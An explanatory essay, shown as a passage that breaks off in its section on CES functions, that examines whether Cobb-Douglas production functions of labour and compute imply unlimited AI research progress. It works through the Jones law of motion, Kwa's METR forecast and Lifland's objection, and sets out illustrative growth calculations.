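# Does growing compute imply unlimited AI progress? Cobb-Douglas models of AI research and their critics

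## How forecasters model AI research with labour and compute

Forecasters often treat AI research as a form of production that turns labour and computing power into better AI software. One widely used formula for this, the Cobb-Douglas function, implies that a fixed group of researchers could reach any speed of progress if they had enough computing power. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, saw this as a reason to avoid the formula. Thomas Kwa used it anyway in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 forecast from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

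### What goes in and what comes out

A production function is a formula that gives the output of a process from the amounts of its inputs. A bakery's function would give loaves per day from the hours its bakers work and the number of ovens it has. An AI company's function gives its research output, R, which is the effective amount of AI research it does per unit of time. Forecasters can't count R directly, so they infer it from how fast the software improves, which makes its units largely a matter of convenience.

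The inputs are labour, L, and compute, C. Labour is the research work of thinking up ideas, writing code, designing experiments and interpreting the results, whether people or AI systems do it. Compute is computing power, in practice time on large clusters of specialised chips.

An AI company uses compute in several ways, and not all of these belong in the same place in the formula. Experiment compute runs experiments, such as training two small models, one with a proposed change and one without, to see whether the change helps. It combines with labour to produce new methods. Training compute trains the final model. More of it makes that model more capable but does not by itself improve the methods. Inference compute runs finished models, either to answer customers' questions or to write code and plan experiments for the company itself. Inference compute used for the company's own work is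 in effect a source of labour.

Forecasters use "compute" to mean different things, and a result about one kind of compute need not hold for another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, pair labour with research compute, and let inference compute determine how many AI researchers a company can run. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses "compute" only for the inference compute that runs automated researchers, and warns that the model therefore cannot show whether a shortage of experiment or training compute would hold back progress. Kwa's METR forecast uses a single variable, C, for all compute.

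Only rough estimates exist of how companies divide their compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI put 10% of its research and development compute into final training runs and 90% into experiments. Whitfill and Wu used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute that year. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since the 90% figure includes any training that did not directly shape a released product. Cunningham and colleagues found no spending data on inference compute used in research, but they quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

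### The Cobb-Douglas function

An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If a company adds 1% to its compute and gets 0.7% more research, the elasticity of research output with respect to compute is 0.7.

The Cobb-Douglas function raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results:

R = L^α · C^ζ

The exponents α and ζ are the elasticities of research output with respect to labour and compute. They stay the same however much labour or compute the company already has, so the twentieth doubling of compute raises research output by the same proportion as the first. If α = 0.2 and ζ = 0.7, doubling the research staff raises output by 15%, doubling compute raises it by 62%, and doubling both raises it by 87%.

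The sum of the exponents gives the returns to scale. If α + ζ equals 1, doubling both inputs doubles output, which economists call constant returns. A sum below 1, like the 0.9 in the example, means a company twice the size does less than twice the research. One reason to expect this is that people who work at the same time get in each other's way or try the same things. Economists usually call this effect "stepping on toes", as does Ord (2026) in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

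One method estimates the exponents from a company's budget. If the last dollar a company spent on chips produced more research than the last dollar it spent on salaries, the company would do better to move money from salaries to chips until the two dollars produced the same amount. Cunningham and colleagues show that at this point, given constant returns, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. The method assumes that companies spend well. If they do not, the shares reflect only what the companies believe about their inputs.

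For research in general, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives cognitive labour an exponent of 0.7, because US statistics show that labour accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development. AI research appears to depend more on computing capital. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) used data on 151 computer-vision models to estimate that a competitive firm researching deep learning, the technique behind current AI, would be roughly five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research is today. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. Kwa's METR forecast puts labour's share of the combined exponents, α/(α + ζ), between 0.12 and 0.35, which fits these figures, but Kwa describes the forecast's parameters as "basically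 educated guesses".

### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes when more of one can readily make up for less of the other. A household that can heat with gas or electricity can use more electricity if gas becomes expensive and be just as warm. Inputs are complements when each is of little use without the other. A delivery firm with ten drivers gains almost nothing from an eleventh van.

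It is not obvious which description fits AI research, and Whitfill and Wu give arguments for each. More labour can substitute for compute if researchers design their experiments more carefully, choose better ones, or learn what they need from small runs. But ideas eventually have to be tested, and if the decisive test is a huge experiment, no amount of thinking can replace it.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures where a pair of inputs falls between these cases. It gives the percentage by which a cost-minimising company would shift the ratio of its inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. Cobb-Douglas is the case σ = 1. If salaries rose by 10% relative to the price of compute, a company with this production function would end up with about 10% more compute per researcher, and the division of its budget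 would stay where it was. (A broader family, the CES functions, allows σ to take other constant values.)

A Cobb-Douglas model multiplies its inputs, so a company with no researchers produces no research, however much compute it has. But if it has some researchers, enough extra compute can make up for any shortage of them. Lifland finds it implausible that compute can compensate without limit.

### From research output to better software

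The production function describes research at a moment. To turn it into a forecast, modellers need what economists call a law of motion, an equation for how something changes over time. They borrow one from the economist Charles Jones:

dS/dt = R · S^(1 − β)

Here S is software efficiency, the factor by which better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for a given AI capability since the starting date. S begins at 1 and reaches 10 when new methods achieve the same capability with a tenth of the compute. The term dS/dt is the rate at which S rises, R is research output, and β is the difficulty exponent.

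Real values of S are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring it by the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They report that algorithmic progress cut this compute by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year. Other estimates they collect range from 1.5 to 10 a year, partly because some cover only the first stage of training and others cover the whole process of building a model.

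The effect of β is easiest to see after dividing both sides by S:

(dS/dt) / S = R · S^(−β)

The left side is now the growth rate of software efficiency. If β were zero, S would drop out of the right side, and constant research effort would produce steady exponential growth forever. When β is above zero, the same effort produces slower growth as S rises. At β = 0.5, a fourfold increase in S halves the growth rate that a given R produces, and a hundredfold increase cuts it to a tenth.

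Economists say that ideas get harder to find, meaning here that research output (R) has to rise in step with S^β to keep software efficiency (S) growing at a steady rate. If software efficiency grows fivefold a year, the rate Kwa's METR forecast assumes for January 2026, and β is 0.5, then research output must grow about 2.2-fold a year to maintain that rate. If R stays constant instead, S^β rises linearly, so at β = 0.5 software efficiency grows roughly with the square of time, which is slower than exponential but still without limit.

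Forecasters expect a positive β because a field can make each discovery only once and tends to make the easy ones first. Tadepalli gives two examples from AI. Developers have already removed duplicated text from their web training data and corrected a poor balance between model size and the amount of training data, so they can't make either gain again. Cunningham and colleagues also cite research on other industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort.

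Treating β as constant is still a simplification, because some lines of improvement reach a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a company whose chips are driven by low-level programs that achieve half the speed the hardware allows. Researchers can at most double that speed.

### Research output, software growth and capability

Suppose a company suddenly and permanently doubles its research output, R. The growth rate of software efficiency, S, doubles at once. S itself is unchanged at first, then rises above its old path. As S rises, the factor S^(−β) lowers the growth rate again, but the software still reaches each later level in half the time it would have taken at the old, constant rate of research. Doubling R, doubling the growth rate of S and doubling S are therefore different events, and a claim that AI has "doubled the speed of research" could refer to more than one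 of them.

Most of these models link software efficiency to AI capability, meaning what the systems can do, through effective compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency, C · S, so a tenfold gain in software efficiency counts the same as a tenfold increase in training compute. The law of motion does not specify how much more a system can do after such a gain, which is a separate empirical question.

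Ord describes a model in which AI systems become more efficient, and therefore more numerous, as a "labour explosion", because its equations include no increase in intelligence. Few people would believe that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, but Tadepalli points out that this follows if research labour is a single quantity that can be added up. Ord nevertheless thinks an efficiency model may be useful as a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Cunningham and colleagues instead raise the possibility that efficiency accelerates while capability does not, for instance because capability has a ceiling. So even if unlimited compute did give unlimited research output, unlimited capability would not follow without some further assumption.

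### Where the models come from

This mathematics comes from theories of economic growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicted earlier theories, which predicted that a larger research effort would make a country's economy grow permanently faster. He proposed a version in which long-run growth depends on factors such as the rate of population growth. In Ord's notation, its central equation is dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β), where A is the stock of ideas, δ is the productivity of a researcher and λ captures the stepping-on-toes effect. Labour (L) is the only research input, and there is no term for compute.

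In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones added machines to the equation. They divided research into many tasks, with people performing some and capital performing those that had been automated. They found that automation's effect on growth depends heavily on how well the tasks substitute for one another. Besiroglu and colleagues then combined capital and labour in a Cobb-Douglas form within Jones's law.

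Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, forecast AI progress by combining Jones-style equations for software and hardware research with a task-by-task account of automation. It simulated how quickly effective compute would grow as AI took over more of the work. Its median estimate was about three years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, extended the approach to the whole economy, including investment decisions and the choice between training and inference compute. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a similar model with 33 parameters. Kwa's version has eight, and its research output is the Cobb-Douglas product of labour and compute.

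## What a Cobb-Douglas function implies when compute grows and labour does not

Lifland's objection concerns a company whose compute grows without limit while its research staff stays the same size. A Cobb-Douglas function implies that such a company's research output, R, has no upper limit, but not that software efficiency, S, becomes infinite by some date. Even a function that capped R would not limit how efficient software eventually becomes.

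### Research output when only compute grows

If labour is constant in the function R = L^α · C^ζ, then L^α is constant and only C^ζ changes. If the company multiplies its compute by k, it multiplies its research output by k^ζ. The size of its staff affects its initial output but not this ratio.

Rounding the midpoints of the ranges in Kwa's METR forecast gives α = 0.21, ζ = 0.69 and β = 0.65. With these values, ten times as much compute makes research 4.9 times as fast. A thousand times as much makes it 117 times as fast, and a million times as much makes it about 13,800 times as fast.

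By the same formula, a given speed-up requires compute to grow by a factor equal to the speed-up raised to the power 1/ζ. A 100-fold speed-up takes about 800 times as much compute, and a 1,000-fold speed-up takes about 22,000 times as much. Research output has no ceiling in this model, meaning that some finite amount of compute will produce any given speed-up.

Compute has diminishing returns here because ζ is below 1. The research gained from one more chip is proportional to C^(ζ − 1), which falls as C rises. After a thousandfold increase in compute, an extra chip adds 12% as much research as it would have at the start, and after a millionfold increase it adds 1.4% as much. Total research keeps growing even as the gain from each extra chip shrinks towards zero.

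If gains shrink fast enough, their total stays below a limit. If the first doubling of compute added 100 units of research, the next 50, the next 25 and so on, the total gain would never exceed 200. Under Cobb-Douglas with ζ = 0.69, every doubling raises the company's research output by 61%, so each doubling adds more research than the one before, although it takes twice as many new chips. In functions that have a ceiling, the percentage gain from each doubling falls towards zero.

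Research output has no ceiling as compute grows, for any positive value of ζ. But if ζ were only 0.1, a 100-fold speed-up would take 10^20 times as much compute. We can therefore infer little from the absence of a ceiling about what a company could do with the compute it might realistically obtain.

### How research accumulates into better software

To find what happens to software, we need the law of motion:

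dS/dt = R · S^(1 − β)

Dividing both sides by S^(1 − β) puts everything that involves S on the left:

S^(β − 1) · dS/dt = R

By the chain rule of calculus, the rate of change of S^β is β · S^(β − 1) · dS/dt. Multiplying both sides by β therefore gives

d(S^β)/dt = β · R

and adding up the changes from the starting date to time t gives

S(t)^β = S₀^β + β · ∫ R dt

Here S₀ is the starting level of software efficiency, which is 1 by definition, and the integral is all the research the company has done since the start. Each unit of research raises S^β by the same amount, whenever the company does it. But each tenfold improvement in software efficiency requires a larger rise in S^β than the one before. With β = 0.65, it takes about 4.5 times as much research.

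One more number makes the formula usable. With S₀ = 1, the fivefold yearly growth that Kwa's forecast assumes at the start sets the initial value of R at the natural logarithm of 5, or about 1.61 per year. The formula then gives the time that software efficiency takes to reach different levels, with labour constant throughout:

| Software efficiency reaches | Compute stays constant | Compute rises 1,000-fold at once, then stays constant | Compute grows 2.6-fold a year | Compute grows 2.6-fold a year, but research output stops rising at 10 times its initial level |
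|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 years | 10 days | 1.8 years | 1.8 years |
| 100 | 18 years | 8 weeks | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 1,000 | 84 years | 9 months | 6.1 years | 10.6 years |
| 1,000,000 | 7,600 years | 65 years | 13 years | 760 years |

These results follow from the equations and are not predictions. The equations leave out, for example, the minimum time an experiment takes to run, no matter how many chips a company has.

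### Three meanings of unlimited progress

"Unlimited progress" can refer to three different claims:

- Unlimited speed: research output has no ceiling as compute rises.
- Unlimited level: software efficiency eventually passes any finite level, given enough time.
- Infinity by a date: software efficiency becomes infinite within a finite time.

Kwa reports Lifland's worry as "infinite progress if compute goes to infinity while labor remains constant". This claim is about how much faster research goes at companies with more and more compute, rather than how a single company progresses over time.

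With constant research output R, the time needed to raise software efficiency from S₀ to S is (S^β − S₀^β) / (β · R). This time is inversely proportional to R, and since compute can raise R without limit, it can make the time arbitrarily short. A millionfold gain in software efficiency takes 7,600 years with the initial amount of compute, one year with about 420,000 times as much, and one day with about 2.2 billion times as much. In the limit of infinite compute, the same researchers would reach any level of software efficiency instantly. Anyone who finds this result absurd is objecting to the unlimited speed of progress that the model implies.

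The claim that S can rise without limit is much weaker, and it holds even if the company never buys another chip. When R is constant, S grows roughly as t^(1/β), or about t^1.54 at β = 0.65, so it eventually passes every finite level.

Cunningham and colleagues classify this kind of growth as "fizzling out". Their classification depends on how much faster S rises when S is 1% higher and the inputs stay the same. In this law of motion, S rises (1 − β)% faster, or 0.35% in the example. If this figure is below 1%, the growth rate falls as the software improves. Growth that fizzles out in this sense can still raise S without limit, even if the growth rate keeps falling.

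The most dramatic of the three claims is that a quantity will reach infinity by some date. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the case where AI capabilities grow this way. Ord calls such growth "singular", because its graph would approach a vertical line at that date. He considers equations in which a quantity's rate of change is proportional to the quantity raised to a power r. Growth is exponential when r is 1, and the quantity reaches infinity in finite time when r is greater than 1. In the law of motion with constant research output, r is 1 − β, which is below 1 for any positive β, so growth is not singular.

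Growing compute does not change this conclusion. If C is finite at every moment and follows a smooth path such as exponential growth, the total research done by any date is finite, and so is S. This remains true if compute grows faster than exponentially, as long as it does not become infinite by some date. The result can change if AI systems supply the labour, because L then rises with S and better software produces more research, but this feedback is an assumption added to the Cobb-Douglas form.

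### Software growth when compute grows every year

If compute grows at a constant rate g, so that C is proportional to e^(g·t), and labour stays constant, research output grows at the rate ζ · g. In the example, compute grows 2.6-fold a year, so g is the natural logarithm of 2.6, or 0.956, and research output grows 1.93-fold a year.

Software efficiency grows at a steady rate only when S^β rises in step with R. Since S^β grows β times as fast as S, this happens when S grows at the rate

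ζ · g / β

The rate of software progress moves towards this rate over time. When software improves faster than this, difficulty rises faster than research output and progress slows; when it improves more slowly, the reverse happens and progress speeds up. In the example the long-run rate is 0.69 × 0.956 / 0.65, or 1.014, so software efficiency eventually grows about 2.8-fold a year.

Software progress that starts at fivefold a year slows to 3.5-fold after one year and 2.9-fold after three. So with a fixed staff and exponentially growing compute, software progress remains exponential in the long run, but at a lower rate than at the start. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive the same long-run relation in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, including a version that combines researchers and experiment compute in a Cobb-Douglas function. They give a half-life of months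 for the adjustment to the lower rate. With the figures used here, the half-life is about a year, and it is shorter when compute grows faster.

The long-run growth rate of software efficiency depends on how fast compute grows, not on how much there is. A company that receives a thousand times as much compute in one delivery will improve its software 117 times as fast at first, but if it receives no more, the growth rate of its software efficiency will fall towards zero. In the table, this company reaches an efficiency of 1,000 within nine months but then needs more than 60 years to reach a million. The company whose compute grows 2.6-fold a year is far behind at first but reaches a million in 13 years.

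For the same reason, if the growth rate of compute, g, halves, the long-run growth rate of S halves too. Whitfill and colleagues estimated how a slowdown could affect the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. They used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, and a simpler model in which experiment compute is the only input to research. On those assumptions, AI that succeeds half the time at month-long tasks arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. Compute growth also slows in Kwa's forecast, to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. At that rate, with labour fixed, software would eventually grow only about 1.27-fold a year.

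Growth of 2.8-fold a year is well below some estimates of recent progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses an estimate that training efficiency doubles about every 4.5 months, or grows 6.3-fold a year. Hiring by AI companies explains part of the difference, but in the example, doubling the staff every year would raise long-run software growth only to about 3.4-fold a year. Automation may explain some of the rest, or recent progress may be faster than its inputs can sustain.

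β may also be lower than 0.65. Kwa's forecast allows values from 0.3 to 1. With fixed labour and the other figures unchanged, software would grow about 9-fold a year in the long run if β were 0.3, and 1.9-fold if it were 1. A β of about 0.41 would keep software growing fivefold a year indefinitely. The long-run pace is therefore very sensitive to β, but the speed-up from a given increase in compute does not depend on it.

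### Limits on research output and limits on software

Someone who rejects unlimited speed might replace Cobb-Douglas with a function that puts a ceiling on research output, R. Software efficiency, S, would still grow without limit, because R would be constant once it reached the ceiling, and constant research output eventually raises S past any finite level. With this law of motion, S stays below some finite level forever only if the total research the company ever does is finite.

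The ceiling still greatly delays later gains. In the last column of the table, research output stops rising after about three and a half years, at ten times its initial level. The company reaches a software efficiency of 100 almost as soon as it would have without the ceiling, but it takes 760 years to reach a million, compared with 13. The ceiling may hardly matter over a short forecast, but over a long one it makes growth far slower than exponential.

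Software efficiency has a ceiling in these models only if the modeller adds one. Ord points out that improvement can never stop under the usual equations, in which difficulty rises as a power of software efficiency, S, and calls this a byproduct of their simple form. Adding a term that starts small and grows until it cancels further gains would make the curve level off. Ord gives several reasons why real progress might level off, including that even the best possible neural network may be far less capable than the best possible algorithm on the same hardware, and that training data may lack information that some skills require.

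Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) includes a limit of this kind. Its model starts from the same law of motion and a Cobb-Douglas function of labour and experiment compute, which on their own would let software improve indefinitely. It then reduces the returns to research by a fixed amount each time software efficiency doubles, until they reach zero and improvement stops. Forethought puts the limit between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the level at which AI can fully automate AI research, and says the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork. In the AI Futures Project's model, progress also eventually levels off at the limits of intelligence.

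A modeller can accept unlimited research speed without accepting unlimited software efficiency, or the reverse. If Cobb-Douglas holds and software efficiency (S) has a limit, more compute gets the company close to that limit sooner but does not take it past the limit. Even then, effective compute, C · S, would keep rising for as long as the company could add physical compute.

### Unlimited labour with fixed compute

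The Cobb-Douglas function treats its two inputs alike, so research output also has no ceiling if compute stays constant and labour grows without limit. This implies that a company with enough researchers could do any amount of research on a single cluster of chips. Anyone who rejects the function because compute cannot make up for a shortage of people without limit also has reason to ask whether people can make up for a shortage of compute.

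The two cases differ because labour and compute have different exponents. With α = 0.21, ten times as much labour makes research 1.6 times as fast, a thousand times as much makes it 4.3 times as fast, and a million times as much makes it 18 times as fast. Making research 100 times as fast would take about 3.3 billion times as much labour, or about 800 times as much compute.

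## Is it absurd that unlimited compute gives unlimited progress?

Kwa's original note for METR paraphrases an objection Lifland made in conversation. Kwa had asked why the AI Futures Model did not use a Cobb-Douglas function, since its plausible range of estimates included one. Lifland replied with "something like" the objection that Cobb-Douglas gives infinite progress if compute goes to infinity while labour remains constant, which is implausible. In the version that METR (2026) edited a day later, the objection covers either input, so it also applies to infinite progress from unlimited labour and constant compute. Unlimited labour is closer to what many forecasters expect, because AI systems that do research add to labour.

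### The objection as an argument

Written out in steps, the objection runs as follows:

1. If research output is a Cobb-Douglas function of labour and compute, a fixed staff can reach any speed of research with enough compute.
2. In reality, no fixed staff could do this.
3. So AI research does not follow a Cobb-Douglas function at every level of compute.
4. Forecasters should not use a function that fails in this way.

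The argument's first step follows from algebra, but its other two claims can be disputed. One is that a fixed research staff could not make progress arbitrarily fast, however much compute it had. The other is that the function's failure at this limit is a reason not to use it in a forecast.

Cobb-Douglas shares this limit with every production function that economics textbooks call "neoclassical". A function is neoclassical if it has constant returns to scale, if more of either input always adds output but adds less each time, and if it meets the Inada conditions, which specify how much an extra unit of an input adds when a company has almost none of that input or an enormous amount. Irmen and Maußner (2014) proved in *Essential Inputs and Unbounded Output* that, given the other properties, the Inada conditions are equivalent to two simpler ones. Output is zero if either input is zero, and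 unlimited if either input is unlimited. The result Lifland finds implausible is therefore part of the textbook definition.

This makes Cobb-Douglas a conventional choice but not necessarily a correct one. Irmen and Maußner observe that economists had justified the Inada conditions mainly by analytical convenience. The conditions also limit how far a model can depart from Cobb-Douglas. Barelli and Pessôa (2003), in *Inada conditions imply that production function must be asymptotically Cobb-Douglas*, argued that any function meeting them must approach Cobb-Douglas at the extremes. Litina and Palivos (2008), in *Do Inada conditions imply that production function must be asymptotically Cobb-Douglas?*, corrected this by showing that the elasticity of substitution must approach 1, but the function itself can be a different one. A modeller who wants a constant elasticity below 1, as Lifland does,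 has to give up the Inada conditions.

The two forecasters otherwise largely agree. In a July note on AI's value to researchers, METR (2026) describes Cobb-Douglas as similar to what the AI Futures Project assumes for labour and compute. The forecasters differ mostly on what happens when one input becomes very large relative to the other.

### Whether an absurd limit counts against a formula

Economists had a similar dispute about natural resources. In 1974 Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz each published a growth model in which output is a Cobb-Douglas function of capital, labour and an exhaustible resource such as oil. With enough capital, such an economy can produce any amount from a small flow of the resource. The ecological economist Herman Daly objected in 1997 that by this logic a cook could make a cake a thousand times larger from the same flour, sugar and eggs, just by stirring faster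 and using bigger bowls and ovens.

Stiglitz (1997), in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, replied that economists write models as if they extend to infinity, "but no one takes these limits seriously". The models were meant for the next 50 to 60 years, when capital can replace some resources. For example, a modern drinks can contains much less aluminium than an older one.

Several of Daly's allies called this an ad hoc excuse, and Couix (2019), in *Natural resources in the theory of production*, found some support for them in the earlier papers. Solow had rejected one modelling assumption in 1974 because it made no sense over the long periods that matter for finite resources. His model was about the level of consumption an economy could sustain forever, and he assumed that a unit of the resource could yield unlimited output because, with any upper bound, that level was zero.

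Stiglitz's defence fits Kwa's forecast better than it fitted his own model, because the forecast doesn't require compute to approach infinity. Kwa estimates when AI will automate 99% of AI research and development, with a median of 2032.

A formula can still be inaccurate well before its limit. Germain (2019), in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, modelled economies whose true production functions respected physical constraints, and checked how well a Cobb-Douglas function reproduced their medium-term paths. The Cobb-Douglas paths had a similar shape and the right orders of magnitude, but some variables were far from their true values. Germain concluded that, where accuracy matters, Cobb-Douglas is acceptable only if the physical constraints are weak.

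One source of Germain's errors should not affect Kwa. Germain used an optimal growth model, in which decisions today depend on the whole future, so a mistake about the distant future also distorts the near term. Kwa specifies the growth of compute and human labour in advance, so the function's implications for infinite compute cannot change the results for 2030. The forecast could still go wrong if real research gets close to a ceiling during the forecast period. Kwa's second reply to Lifland is that the ratio of labour to compute changes too little for this to matter much.

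### Kwa's first reply

Kwa also denies that the limit is absurd. Kwa writes that with infinite compute, developers would still take days to weeks to reach superintelligence, "meaning a 100x-1000x speedup". The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Once developers had it, infinite compute might let them develop algorithms in months that would take humans billions of years with current compute. The later version adds that a literally infinite pool of labour could calculate training runs by hand and write down the best possible AI weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without any experiment compute.

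Kwa does not derive these figures, but they are consistent with a wait of five to six years at the normal pace. Two days at 1,000 times that pace, or three weeks at 100 times, would cover about the same amount of research.

Anyone who makes the claim about days to weeks concedes much of Lifland's point. Under Cobb-Douglas, developers with infinite compute would not have to wait at all. If infinite compute speeds up research only 1,000-fold, then either research output has a ceiling or something outside the function causes the delay.

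A ceiling in this range would put Kwa very near Lifland's function. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* tabulates the maximum speed of software progress when labour is unlimited and compute is fixed. Converted to elasticities of substitution, the maximum is about 100 at 0.87, which is the AI Futures Model's median estimate, and about 1,000 at 0.91. Only at exactly 1 is it infinite. The numbers match a function that gives the two inputs equal weight, so they would be the same for unlimited compute and fixed labour. (The AI Futures Model's own ceiling also depends on other parameters.)

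The delay could instead be a fixed setup time. Developers might need a week to write a program that searches for better algorithms, after which infinite compute would finish the search at once. A harder problem, one that would take 5,000 years at the normal pace, would take five years with a 1,000-fold ceiling but only about a week if setup were the only delay. Kwa's wording is ambiguous, though the word "speedup" suggests a ceiling.

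Kwa's claim about billions of years concerns a different scenario from Lifland's objection, which holds labour constant. After superintelligence arrives, AI systems do the research, and infinite compute can run an infinite number of them, so both inputs are unlimited. Output is then unlimited even if labour and compute are complements, because complementarity caps output only while one input is fixed. Kwa could therefore be right about the billions of years even if Lifland is right about the function.

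This part of the reply is more relevant to Kwa's forecast as a whole, in which only the number of human researchers is fixed in advance. The share of tasks that AI can do rises with effective compute, and people concentrate on the remaining tasks, so more compute indirectly adds labour. If Lifland is objecting that the whole forecast gives unlimited progress when compute is unlimited and the human staff is constant, it is reasonable to answer that AI would be doing the work by then. But the forecast would give unlimited progress even if it capped what a fixed amount of labour could do, so this answer is not an argument for Cobb-Douglas.

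### Training a model by hand

The example of infinite labour has a similar problem. People who carry out a training run by hand are working as a computer. If their calculations count as compute, then compute is not constant in the example. If they do not count, the example may show that labour can replace compute entirely, but Cobb-Douglas excludes this because it implies that there is no research without compute, however many people there are.

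It might also be slow. In ordinary training, a program adjusts the weights many times, and each adjustment starts from the result of the one before. Suppose a run needs a million adjustments, each with a thousand calculations that people must do in order, and each calculation takes ten seconds. The run would then take about 300 years, even with unlimited people sharing the work within each adjustment.

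A literally infinite workforce could avoid this by giving every possible set of weights to a different team and keeping the set that scores best. This takes little longer than testing one model, but it requires a test that identifies the best model, which infinite labour does not automatically provide.

### What very large compute could replace

Compute can replace some knowledge through brute force. *Moore's Law*, a commentary on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, gives several examples. Developers who did not know how to build an intelligent system could in principle simulate evolution until something useful appeared. A program could play Go by examining every possible continuation of the game, although this would take far more compute than exists. AIXI, a theoretical AI design, would get excellent results with infinite compute.

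These examples make unlimited research speed less absurd, but they do not show that Cobb-Douglas describes it. AIXI needs infinite compute, whereas Cobb-Douglas implies that a finite amount is enough for any finite speed-up. Exhaustive search needs only finite compute, but its returns can fall very quickly. Looking one move further ahead in Go multiplies the number of positions a program must examine by the number of legal moves. If research by brute force worked like this, output might have no ceiling, but each doubling of compute would increase it by a smaller percentage than the last, rather than by the constant percentage that Cobb-Douglas requires.

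Infinite software efficiency at infinite compute could also add very little capability, because better algorithms save compute and a company with unlimited compute has no need to save any. *Moore's Law* makes the related point that working out what you are doing is, in a sense, finding more efficient ways to do things that were already possible.

Much of researchers' skill also goes into saving compute. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers told interviewers that abundant AI labour could extract more insight from limited compute through better experimental design, better choice of projects and smaller-scale tests. The interviews were not about companies with vast compute, but it follows that such a company could skip many of these methods. It could run every proposed experiment at full size and at the same time, instead of guessing from small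 models which ideas will work on large ones. Those guesses can be wrong, so running the full-size experiments might give better results as well as faster ones.

### What it could not replace

People would still have to propose the experiments and decide what to do with the results. Even a small amount of this work sets a low limit on the speedup. If human decisions that compute cannot shorten take up 1% of a project's current time, the project can never go more than 100 times as fast. If they take up 0.1%, the limit is 1,000 times. These percentages are illustrative, but they give the same range as Kwa's estimate. A program can take over some decisions, such as picking the model with the lowest error. When it takes over decisions that need judgement, compute is again supplying labour.

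Other delays come from steps that have to happen in order. The researchers Forethought interviewed said the time experiments take to run would constrain progress even with abundant cognitive labour. With more chips, researchers can split each step of a training run across more machines, but each step still can't start until the previous one has finished. An unlimited number of chips at today's speed would leave this limit in place, while infinitely fast chips would remove it. Kwa's single variable for compute does not distinguish between the two.

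Compute is also a poor substitute for data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained language models on a fixed 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) with no limit on compute. With standard methods, making the model larger or repeating the text more often eventually made its predictions worse, because the model fitted details of the training text that did not carry over to new text. A penalty on large weights, up to 30 times stronger than usual, prevented this. The error then fell steadily as models grew, but towards a floor of 3.43. According to the fitted curve, a model with 1.4 billion parameters is within about 0.04 of that floor.

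Kim and colleagues lowered the floor to 3.34 by averaging the predictions of many separately trained models, and to 3.27 by retuning those models for averaging. They estimate that the standard method, even with infinite compute, would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best combination of techniques. Unlimited compute therefore substituted for only about a fivefold increase in data, and only after researchers had found better ways to use the compute. The experiment doesn't show how much further new methods could lower the floor.

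*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work that similarly found that up to four passes through the same text are almost as useful as new text, after which the gains from more compute shrink rapidly. These limits apply to training compute, so they affect a model's capability more directly than a company's pace of research. Some kinds of research may avoid them if AI systems can generate useful training data.

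Lifland's preferred function also leaves out this problem. The AI Futures Model assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Lifland moved a median forecast from the model's result of late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and possible data bottlenecks. A shortage of data could slow progress whatever the elasticity between labour and compute.

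## Functions that set a ceiling on what compute can do

The AI Futures Model combines labour and experiment compute in a CES function that makes them slight complements. According to Kwa's METR forecast, the reason for using this function is that it prevents infinite compute from producing infinite progress. The height of the ceiling depends on two numbers that nobody has measured well.

### The CES function and its limits

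CES stands for "constant elasticity of substitution". *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) traces the two-input version to a 1956 paper by Robert Solow, which Kenneth Arrow and colleagues extended in 1961. Applied to AI research, it is

R = (w · C^ρ + (1 − w) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The share weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). For convenience, each input is counted as a multiple of its starting amount, so C, L and R all begin at 1.

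Suppose ρ is negative, labour stays constant and compute grows. A negative power of a large number is small, so C^ρ shrinks towards zero, and the compute term disappears from the sum. What remains is the ceiling:

R → (1 − w)^(1/ρ) · L

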